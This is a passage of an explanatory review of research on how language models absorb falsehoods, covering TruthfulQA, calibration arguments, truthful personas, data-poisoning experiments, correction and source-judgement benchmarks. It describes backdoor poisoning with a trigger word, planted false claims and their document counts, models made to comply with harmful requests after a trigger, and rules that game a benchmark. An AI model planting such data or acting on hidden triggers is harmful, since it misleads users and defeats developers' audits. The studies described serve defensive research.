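The title still calls truth a "compression artifact", but Krestnikov has withdrawn the explanation behind it, which was that training favours one correct rule because it is a shorter description of the data than thousands of unrelated errors. The main evidence in the paper's first version was that adding a second false rule raised the model's score on the simple comparison from 47% to 79%. But the correct answer's share of all the answers barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. A second experiment made a single false rule longer to describe by having it store up to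 64 constants instead of one. If the explanation were right, the correct answer's share should have risen, but it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

The 55.6% result is also an exception to the main finding, because training there favored the truth over a simple, consistent false rule. That rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception.

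These results support only the fairly narrow conclusion that the training objective alone doesn't reliably filter out a falsehood that is consistent and as common as the truth. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and most were trained only on mathematics. A false claim on the web usually conflicts with a lot of other text. For example, a claim that Paris is outside France conflicts with maps and train timetables. A large model might use such conflicts to favour the truth, and Krestnikov's experiments don't rule that out.

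### TruthfulQA and the effect of model size

TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark by Lin and colleagues, focuses on mistakes that many people make. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The team wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tested them on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. Scores on such a set are a poor estimate of how often a model is wrong on ordinary questions.

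The best model, GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed. GPT-3 reached 58% with a prompt that described a careful professor who avoids common myths and declines to comment when unsure. With the standard prompt, it scored 20.4%. The share of answers that were both true and informative was 18.2% with the standard prompt and 21.4% with the professor prompt, so most of the gain in truthfulness came from answers that told the user little.

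Larger models did worse, with the share of truthful answers falling from 37.0% for a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters to 20.4% for the one with 175 billion. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model's answer was that you smash a mirror, and the largest model's was that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues attributed the decline to larger models being better at learning what people write, including their superstitions. To check whether odd wording was the cause, they changed one to three words in each question to remove the misconception, for example by asking about chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies. Larger models did better on the changed questions.

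That is good evidence that the models were copying human errors, but weaker evidence that small models were more truthful in any useful sense. The small models avoided falsehoods partly by giving uninformative answers. Over the same range of sizes, the share of GPT-3's answers that were both true and informative rose from 14.2% to 18.2%.

The downward trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest, and that the strongest one tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. Scores seem to rise with size even in base models, which have not been through post-training. Among models of similar general ability, post-trained models score substantially higher than base models. The researchers were less sure how base models would score if they had to write their own answers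 instead of choosing from a list.

Very small models may still show something like the old pattern. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared the public scores of 63 base models. Among small models, TruthfulQA scores fell as scores on a reasoning test rose, but among larger ones both rose together. The turning point varied from about 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, and some families with carefully selected training data showed no decline. These are correlations between families that differ in many ways. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy rose with size in every family it tested, but the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) scored 22.4% on TruthfulQA, below the roughly 26% expected from guessing.

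Some of the improvement may have little to do with truth. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and his co-authors responded with a version that offers one right and one wrong answer. They found that models' scores on the two versions were closely related, which suggests that models had not exploited the flaw much.

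The new version is also flawed, because the way an answer is written can hint at whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) picked the true answer 68.9% of the time without seeing the question, using only six features such as length, hedging and the number of negative words. The paper's project page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is natural in a test about myths, where the right answer is often "No", but it lets a model score well by denying things. The team removed answer pairs until the six features barely helped, which left 476 of the 790. Models kept roughly the same order on the smaller set, so the benchmark can still rank them, but a high score does not show that a model knows which beliefs are myths. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have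 trained on them. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), a study of truthfulness in several languages, found that multiple-choice scores agreed less closely with human ratings than an AI judge reading full answers did.

### Errors from clean text and errors from copying

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model makes errors even after training on error-free text. Their proof depends on calibration, which means that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. They also explain why the training objective produces calibration. Suppose a group of statements makes up a share r of the text, and the model gives the group a total probability of q. Multiplying the probability of each statement in the group by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, changes the loss at the rate q − r when s = 1. If q and r differ, a small change in s reduces the loss, so training tends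 to move q toward r.

Kalai and colleagues apply this calculation to statements whose probability exceeds a threshold, but it works for any group of statements. If the group is all the false statements in the text, a model that can make the adjustment will tend to give falsehoods the same total probability they have in the text, as in the Canberra example but across a whole corpus.

On clean text, the errors come from facts such as unknown birthdays, because a calibrated model spreads its probability over many plausible dates, nearly all of them false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, reached this result in a simpler setting. The result doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything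 else. It would never make up a fact, but it would be a badly calibrated model of human text.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and a correct answer earns one. A model that is right 90% of the time breaks even by answering, and a less confident one scores better by saying that it doesn't know.

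The proposed rule would improve how a model handles disputed claims, but not widely copied falsehoods. Suppose a model's confidence matches the frequencies in its training text. If half the documents repeat a false claim and half deny it, the model's confidence in either answer is 0.5, and under the rule it should decline to answer. If 95% of the documents repeat the false claim, the model's confidence in it is 0.95, so it would give the wrong answer.

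The argument that tests reward guessing also explains less about why copied falsehoods survive. A test with a correct answer key gives no points for the knuckle myth, so developers have a reason to teach the model the right answer. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training does reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They list copied errors under "garbage in, garbage out" but don't analyze them formally, since their main theorem assumes error-free training text. The theorem therefore can't predict which of the web's falsehoods a model will repeat. Better scoring also won't correct a claim that nobody has put in a test, such as the one about Eastmere's water.

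### Truthful and untruthful personas

A model's predictions depend on the kind of text it is continuing as well as on how often a claim appears in its training text. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that truthful authors resemble one another in what they assert and how they write. The paper calls a group of similar authors a persona. A model that can infer the kind of author from a few sentences will predict the rest more accurately and reduce its loss. If this is right, a model can give a true answer that is rare in its training text when the question resembles the writing of people who are usually right.

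The first test used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. A simple classifier predicted whether the model's answer would be truthful, based on its internal state after it had processed the question but before it wrote anything. The classifier scored about 65% on a standard measure of accuracy, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca, training it further on a small set of examples. After training on true answers to most of TruthfulQA's questions, it answered 74% of the remaining questions truthfully, up from 39%. Training on false answers reduced the figure to 10%. The training questions and the remaining questions covered unrelated facts, and training on ordinary trivia brought no improvement, so the researchers conclude that the model had switched persona rather than learned new facts.

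Some of that gain may come from learning to say "No". Joshi and colleagues mention this risk, and the later count of negations in TruthfulQA makes it more serious. Their results on a separate set of 83 misconceptions are a better guide. Training on true answers raised the score from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%, a clear effect. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the effect of training on false answers carries over to other topics than that the effect of training on true answers does.

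In a third test, the researchers trained small models on invented arithmetic so that they could control who told the truth. Each equation was labelled with its author's name, and each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, respectively. In one corpus, some authors were nearly always truthful and others nearly always untruthful. When a new author had been truthful about three operators, the model predicted the true meaning for the fourth as well. In the other corpus, each of the main authors was truthful about only some operators, so there was no group of generally truthful authors. The model trained on that corpus predicted the false meaning for the same new author, because the most similar author in the corpus had used it.

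This shows that a shared persona can make truthfulness spread, at least in a tiny model given the author's name on every line. Web pages rarely label their authors so clearly, and honest writers disagree more than those in the experiment did. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect without named authors. When true statements tended to appear near other true statements, a one-layer model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which lowered its loss.

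In larger models the effect looks less stable. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested copies of the open model OLMo 3 saved at different points in pretraining. They showed each copy some obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about surprising ones, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The copies switched back and forth between judging what was true and judging what sounded true, rather than improving steadily. In another test, the 32-billion-parameter model read roughly 90 biographical details and had to work out that they described Hitler. From 2 trillion tokens of training onwards it named him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him swung between 20% and 95% from one saved copy to the next. That test concerns famous people rather than truthful authors, but it suggests a model's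 grasp of a persona can depend on exactly when training stops.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) offers mixed evidence from post-training. Training models to be truthful lowered their rate of what the study calls risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training against those dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. A single persona behind both would produce this pattern, but training against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) hardly changed either rate. If one honest persona controlled all three, that training should also have reduced false answers.

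Nobody has yet established which features lead a model to treat an author as truthful. Joshi and colleagues accept that these features may be superficial. Krestnikov cites earlier research in which models followed the more formal text when claims conflicted. If formality is one of the features, a state news agency's polished article could benefit from it as much as an encyclopaedia, while a correct but badly spelled forum post would not.

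## How many false documents it takes, and what correction undoes

A developer who finds propaganda in a training corpus needs to know how much of it would change the model, and whether later training could undo the change. In experiments, the amount needed has ranged from 250 documents to half or more of the training text about a fact. The range is wide mainly because some experiments taught a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase, called a trigger, while others taught it a false claim that can turn up in answers to ordinary questions.

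### What the 250 documents taught

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in training data to change what a model does. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The work was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens.

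With 250 of these documents, models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. A hundred documents were not enough. Larger models trained on more clean text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the attack succeeded on both.

None of these models learned a false claim, and a user who never typed the trigger would have noticed nothing. DFRLab's article on the Pravda network nevertheless cites the experiment as evidence that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, while the Llama model DFRLab tested has 405 billion.

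A trigger is probably easier to teach than a false claim because it appears nowhere else in the training text, so adding clean text does not contradict the link between SUDO and gibberish. Accurate reports about Ukraine, however, do contradict a false story about laboratories there. Souly and colleagues also taught models to switch from English to German and to comply with harmful requests. The number of documents again mattered more than their share of the text, but both behaviours needed a trigger. Anthropic writes in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

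### How much text a false claim needs

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested attacks with and without a trigger. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then post-trained them. For the attack without a trigger, they wrote dialogues in which an assistant always gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison or always recommended one product over another. These dialogues made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 100 million tokens.

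After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, even on questions that were not in the training text. One told a user that Texas is slightly smaller than California. The paper reports success with only 0.001% of the training text, but only in making models produce gibberish after a trigger. The team did not try smaller amounts for false claims. The planted dialogues had the same question-and-answer form as the test, so news articles making the same claims might have had less effect.

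Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used documents more like those on the web. They had an AI model write news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that treated a false claim as true, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a finished model with 70 billion parameters, on them. They tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per claim. The model typically began to repeat the false claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

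That is 8 to 40 times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment. But these documents were shorter, so the difference in total text was smaller, at 1 to 5 million tokens compared with about 420,000. Zhang and colleagues used a similar amount, about a million tokens for each of their 100 comparisons, if they divided the text evenly.

These figures make it doubtful that the Pravda pages in Common Crawl could teach a large model many specific falsehoods on their own. At the pass rates that Graf and colleagues measured, leaving out the test for English, about 5,500 of the 40,000 English Pravda pages would survive filtering, spread over many stories. This estimate is rough because the rates come from pages with readers' comments, and it leaves out copies on other sites. A model may also learn a claim from fewer documents if no other text contradicts it.

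The amount of accurate text on the same subject matters as well. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, further trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France, and varied how much of it was false. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the text was false, 27–33% when half was false, and more than 55% when at least 90% was false. These rates were lower than the share of false text, probably because the models had already learned the correct answers in their original training.

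### Medical misinformation at 0.001%

A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber and colleagues found harm from a much smaller share of false text. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the study, the researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular open training dataset, by adding AI-generated medical falsehoods. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions increased by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Reviewers with clinical expertise judged the harm without knowing which model had written each passage.

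This does not necessarily conflict with Churina and colleagues' result. The 0.001% is a share of the whole dataset, most of which is not about medicine, so the falsehoods could have been a much larger share of the text on a narrow medical topic.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. A few planted falsehoods affect only a few of the questions in a broad test, so a developer could release a damaged medical model with good scores. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores can't serve as the main sign that a medical model is safe.

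Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Their screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of alarms that were correct, so these figures imply that about one alarm in five was false. False alarms would probably make up a larger share in ordinary use, where fewer answers are harmful than in a test set. The screen also leaves the falsehood inside the model, and it can check only claims that its database covers.

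| Study | What the text taught | Trigger | Amount that had an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Yes | 250 documents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Yes | 0.001% of all training text |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wrong answers to comparisons | No | 0.1% of all training text |
| Alber and colleagues | Medical falsehoods | No | 0.001% of all training text |
| Slocum and colleagues | One detailed false claim | No | 2,000–10,000 documents, in fine-tuning |
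| Churina and colleagues | Wrong answers to known facts | No | Half the text on those facts, for about 30% false answers |

### How deeply a model holds a planted claim

A model might repeat a false claim when asked about it directly but ignore it in every other task. To test this, Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, one at a time, using 40,000 documents for each. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model trained on that claim to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

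The models generally used the false claims in such tasks, except for the most implausible ones. Most answers stayed the same when the researchers told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. Most also stayed the same in another test, where a second AI model argued against the claim for four turns. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, more reasoning before the answer made almost no difference. When the researchers put a false claim in the prompt instead of the training text, the model used it in tasks but often dropped it when challenged.

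Claims that contradict basic science were less stable. A model trained to say that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the false law in physics problems. But when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it, the model said the law was false.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers on a smaller model's internal states to tell planted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events. This method may work worst on political disinformation, where it would be most useful, because most political disinformation also makes plausible claims about recent events.

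Joshi and colleagues' work on personas suggests that models might trust some kinds of authors more than others. Slocum and colleagues found only weak support for this. It made no difference whether the documents named real experts, invented ones or none, though replacing technical language with everyday words made the false claims somewhat less effective. Using more varied documents hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased how far a claim spread to related subjects.

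### The capital-guessing experiment

In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) compared a model's direct answers with decisions based on its output. They continued training eight models on text that included 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They also trained a matched copy of each model on the same text with the true capitals, so the comparison separates the effect of the falsehoods from the effect of extra training.

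They then used the models in a game called *Guess the Capital*, which never appeared in the training text. Each round has eight cards, each with a city on it. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is among four of the cities. Every card has its own pattern of seven answers, and a fixed program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Any two patterns differ in four places, so one wrong answer cannot change the result.

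In the direct test, the researchers gave each model the start of a sentence about a country's capital and compared the probabilities it assigned to the true and false cities. The false city was more probable in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, false training raised the share of rounds that ended on the false city by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

| Model | False city on direct questions | False city in the game, after true and false training | Correct city in the game, after true and false training |
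|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9%, 21.3% | 56.5%, 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6%, 5.6% | 88.7%, 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8%, 4.9% | 91.4%, 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4%, 6.8% | 84.7%, 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1%, 2.8% | 95.8%, 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1%, 13.4% | 88.1%, 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3%, 2.7% | 99.4%, 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6%, 6.4% | 84.2%, 78.9% |

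The direct test probably overstates the damage, because its sentences resemble the training statements. Tian and Rizoiu made those statements from templates, and Slocum and colleagues' finding about variety suggests that a model trained on repetitive text learns an answer but doesn't apply it much in other contexts. The capitals of major countries are also very well established, which makes it harder to train a model to adopt a false one deeply.

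### Why a correct answer does not show that a model is clean

Asking a model directly can also fail to reveal damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained the two smallest Qwen models on 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000. In 15 of 33 cases, each model still ranked the true capital above the false one, so an auditor would have passed those facts. Yet those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which the program switched from the true city to the false one with the smallest model, and 12 of 18 with the next. Two models trained only on true statements differed in this way in about three rounds at the smallest size and one or two at the next.

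A direct question shows only which answer is more probable, and training can narrow the gap without reversing it. For the facts that passed this test in the smallest model, the true capital was typically about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one before the false training, and about 1.2 times as probable after it. When the gap is that small, a change in wording can be enough to produce the wrong answer.

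Some of the damage also looks unrelated to the planted claim. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, but choices of the false city rose by only 10.3. If some of a model's seven answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the full set may best match a third city, and an auditor who searched for "Berlin" would miss that error.

As in the medical study, a broad benchmark did not reveal the false training data. On a test of 14,042 questions in many subjects, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower after training on false capitals. But the copy trained on true capitals lost almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference between the two copies could easily be chance.

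### The Australian bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu also used a false claim that had circulated on Facebook in January 2020, that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 faced charges of lighting fires on purpose.

The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text, with three training runs for each. The posts filled 100 passages and made up 1.76% of the training text. The researchers then gave each trained model 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

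After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers asserted that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 came from prompts that never mentioned arson. The three training runs on the false posts produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12, so the exact rate is uncertain. No run on the corrected posts or neutral text produced more than one.

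Only seven of the 15 answers gave the false figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the answers. To find out which part of the posts led models to repeat the false story, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. When passages used the phrase "arrests for arson", models asserted arrests in 58.3% of answers if the number was 24 and in 66.7% if it was 183. When passages described charges over deliberately lit fires, models never asserted arrests with either number.

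The models also repeated the false number less often later in training, but its effect remained. In a separate test, the researchers asked how many people faced charges over deliberate fires and checked whether the answer exceeded 50 or 100, as a decision rule might. Between an early and a late point in training, replies that gave 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3. Wrong results on the two thresholds rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 because the models still gave numbers that were too high. However, models trained on neutral text got 68 of 96 wrong, so much of the error did not come from the posts. The corrected posts reduced the wrong results to 48 of 96.

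### Whether only retraining removes a falsehood

The experiments show that some remedies cheaper than a full retrain fail. They do not support DFRLab's stronger claim that once harmful content is in a model's weights, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain".

Further training on text without the falsehood does not reliably remove it. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching test, the planted behaviour slowly weakened as the model trained on clean text. But when Tian and Rizoiu tested false capitals, answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 after further training on text that left out the countries concerned.

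Ordinary post-training removes some planted behaviours but not others. In Zhang and colleagues' models, it removed the effect of a trigger meant to make them comply with harmful requests, but the models still gave wrong answers to factual comparisons.

Training on the true statements works better. In one test by Tian and Rizoiu, where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. But they chose the right card in only 10.8% of rounds of the game, worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never read the falsehoods chose it in 88.4% of rounds after the same correction.

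The corrected models had apparently lost the ability to answer this kind of question, because they said yes about half the time whether yes was right or wrong. The program picked the false city in only 25 of 825 rounds, so it would be wrong to conclude that the false capitals were still hidden in the models. The result comes from one model and three runs. When the researchers instead placed false statements beside the true ones, which is closer to how the web works, correction restored the true answers and the models still chose correctly in 82.7% of rounds. They did not score consistently worse than corrected models that had never been trained on false statements.

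Slocum and colleagues' experiments are also evidence against DFRLab's claim. They replaced true knowledge with falsehoods in a 70-billion-parameter model without retraining it from scratch, and the 40,000 documents for each falsehood cost about $80 to generate. The same method could presumably replace a falsehood with the truth, at least if a developer has identified the falsehood.

Researchers have also tried to repair models without training on corrections. Churina and colleagues copied internal states from a clean model into a poisoned one while it processed a question, which reversed up to 56.8% of the false preferences. This method requires a clean copy of the model. Machine unlearning methods instead try to remove the influence of particular training examples. *MUBox* (2025) tested several on image classifiers and found that their success varied greatly with the type of attack.

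Retraining only works if the developer finds the false text first. *Potion* (2024) studied attacks with triggers, assuming that the developer had found only some of the poisoned examples. Retraining from scratch without those examples removed 40.68% of the poison's effect, because the model learned from the remaining ones again. The study's unlearning method removed 93.72%. Nobody has shown that this result carries over to false claims in language models, but the problem of undetected text clearly does, since much propaganda sits on ordinary websites that blocklists miss.

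## How models judge the sources they read

When a chatbot searches the web, it can find pages that contradict what the model learned in training. The model should change its answer only if the page is correct. Unlike a falsehood in the training data, a false page does no lasting damage to the model, but it can still lead to a wrong answer for the user.

### When a document contradicts the model

A careful reader would consider how sure they were of what they already believed, who published the page, whether the claim is plausible and whether anyone else has independently reported it. Early tests suggested that models did this badly. In one, ClashEval, models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one from a retrieved document more than 60% of the time, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in software. They did so less often when the error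 was more implausible, so they were not simply copying whatever they read.

A model that ignored every document would get a perfect score on that test, but it would be useless for questions about recent events. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the choice between conflicting sources an unresolved research question. It recommends asking a model the same question with a verified update, with a plausible but false update, and with too little evidence to decide. Researchers could then tell whether the model had become better at choosing between sources or just easier to persuade.

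### Learn2Discern

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) introduce Learn2Discern, a benchmark for measuring how much a claim's source affects a model's answer. In each trial, they ask the model a question with a numerical answer and record its reply, P₁. They then tell the model that a named news outlet said the answer is C, ask for its answer again and record the second reply, P₂.

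The 4,248 questions come from trivia collections, World Bank statistics, American opinion surveys and real people's searches. To produce C, the researchers multiply the true answer, T, by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, so the claim is true only when the multiplier is 1. They attribute it to one of 132 real news sites, half of them reliable according to a score that combines several professional ratings. They then calculate:

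Update size: Δ = |P₁ − P₂|

Source discernment: ρ(Δ, R), where R is the site's reliability score

Improvement: I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

Truth discernment: ρ(Δ, I)

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Source discernment is high if a model changes its answer more for reliable sites. Truth discernment is high if the model changes its answer more when the claim is closer to the truth than its first answer was.

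Suppose a model is asked how many pupils per teacher a country had in 1984. It first answers 40, but the true figure is 30. An unreliable site gives 60, and the model changes its answer to 50, doubling its error from 10 to 20. The update size is 10, and the improvement is |40 − 30| − |60 − 30| = −20, which is negative because the site's claim was further from the truth than the model's first answer. In a second trial, a reliable newspaper gives the correct figure, 30, and the model moves only from 40 to 36. The update size is 4 and the improvement is 10. The model moved further for the less reliable source and the less accurate claim, so this pair of trials would lower both of its scores.

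Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, source discernment was close to zero in every model, from 0.02 to 0.06. Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. The researchers compared pairs of trials that had the same question and multiplier but different sites. The update was larger for the more reliable site in only 51% to 52% of pairs. Ties count as half, and models kept their first answer in 48% of all trials, which pulls the figure towards 50%. Even so, a model that weighed sources well should score clearly above 52%.

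The models mostly ignored which outlet had made a claim. Their answers correlated only weakly with the outlet's popularity (0.07) and even less with its reliability (0.03).

Larger and newer models had better truth discernment and kept their correct answers more often when given a wrong claim. GPT-5 kept 92% of them, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5. But their source discernment was no better, and GPT-5 scored lower on it than GPT-4o. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model detect a doubtful claim, while judging a source requires knowledge of particular outlets, which training may not supply.

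A model can't realistically get a perfect score on either measure. If it can't estimate how many pupils there were per teacher, it can't determine whether 30 or 60 is closer to the truth. The researchers also varied reliability and accuracy independently, so they were as likely to attribute a figure three times too high to a reputable newspaper as to a disreputable site, and a sensible reader might doubt that the newspaper had printed it. But neither point explains why a source's reliability made almost no difference when the model was uncertain, which is when it should matter most.

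The models also used outside claims best on the question sets they already answered well. They were nearly twice as accurate about rich OECD countries as about other countries, so a search may help least where training has left the largest gaps.

### Misjudging a source and ignoring a correct judgement

A model could score badly on source discernment because it misjudges which outlets are reliable, or because it judges them correctly but doesn't use those judgements when it answers. To distinguish between the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to rate each outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to change their answers more when the outlet was reliable.

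The models' ratings correlated moderately with the professional scores (0.41), and the size of their updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings. The models therefore rated sources imperfectly and did not fully follow their own ratings, even though the instructions told them to use the ratings they had just written. Measured against the professional scores, source discernment with this prompt was 0.089, which is better than without it but still very low.

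Of the other prompts, one that asked the model to think step by step improved two measures related to truth. Another, which asked it to check first whether its original answer was correct, helped it keep correct answers. A third described the task as Bayesian updating, a formal method for combining earlier beliefs with new evidence. It improved source discernment but made models change their answers too much and abandon more correct ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend such instructions as an easy measure for search systems, which seems reasonable if developers check what else each instruction changes.

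In the basic prompt, a user reports what an outlet said, which could sound like hearsay. The researchers therefore tested GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini with two other wordings. One stated that a web search had verified the quotation, and the other presented it as a retrieved snippet. Source discernment remained between 0.002 and 0.037, so the hearsay explanation is unlikely, though neither wording involved a real search.

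Models can have quite accurate information about famous outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) gave image-reading models screenshots of the same articles under different newspaper names and asked whether the source was credible. One model's scores for eight well-known outlets correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings. This is much higher than the 0.41 in Learn2Discern, probably because Learn2Discern includes many obscure sites. However, the same model still judged an article from a reputable outlet credible when the text contained warning signs of poor reporting, so information about an outlet's reputation can also lead a model to miss a bad article.

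### The SMeL Test

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) used sources that differ much more obviously. They had GPT-4o write documents in the style of Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction website and an unattributed conspiracy tract. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so no model could know the answers from training. Each document had a web address or other source label, and they instructed the model being tested to ignore untrustworthy sources.

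The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the only document containing the answer is untrustworthy, and the model should respond "I don't know". In the second, a reliable document and an unreliable one give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable one. In the third, the model writes a factual summary and should leave out anything that appears only in the unreliable document. The table shows error rates when the unreliable source was fan fiction and the reliable one, if any, was in the style of Britannica.

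| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from fan fiction alone | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Choose Britannica's figure over the story's | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Keep the story's claims out of a summary | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

Every model had an error rate above 35% on the first task, and most repeated the untrustworthy answer almost every time. This task most resembles the search about Eastmere's water, in which the only relevant page is a bad one. Models did much better when a good source was also present, so they could tell the two apart, but they rarely declined to answer when they had only a bad source.

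Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do much better across all three tasks, but their results clearly support this only for the second. On that task, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had an error rate of 8% or less in 11 of 12 pairings of sources, while GPT-4o's ranged from 10% to 34%. On the first task, o3 did no better than GPT-4o, and its summaries included unreliable claims more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, did better than both on the first task and usually on the third.

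A model can identify a bad source and use it anyway. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that a piece of fan fiction was creative writing and that it should use the document with caution. Its draft then mentioned grants, which only the story described, and its final summary named the story's invented "Climate Resilience Grant Program".

Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested pairs of real articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting a conflicting detail such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini failed to give the Reuters version 24% of the time. In nearly all of these cases it answered "I don't know", which counted as an error, rather than repeating the false detail. When asked to explain, it usually said that Reuters was more trustworthy, but it had not used this to choose an answer.

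### Which kinds of source models prefer

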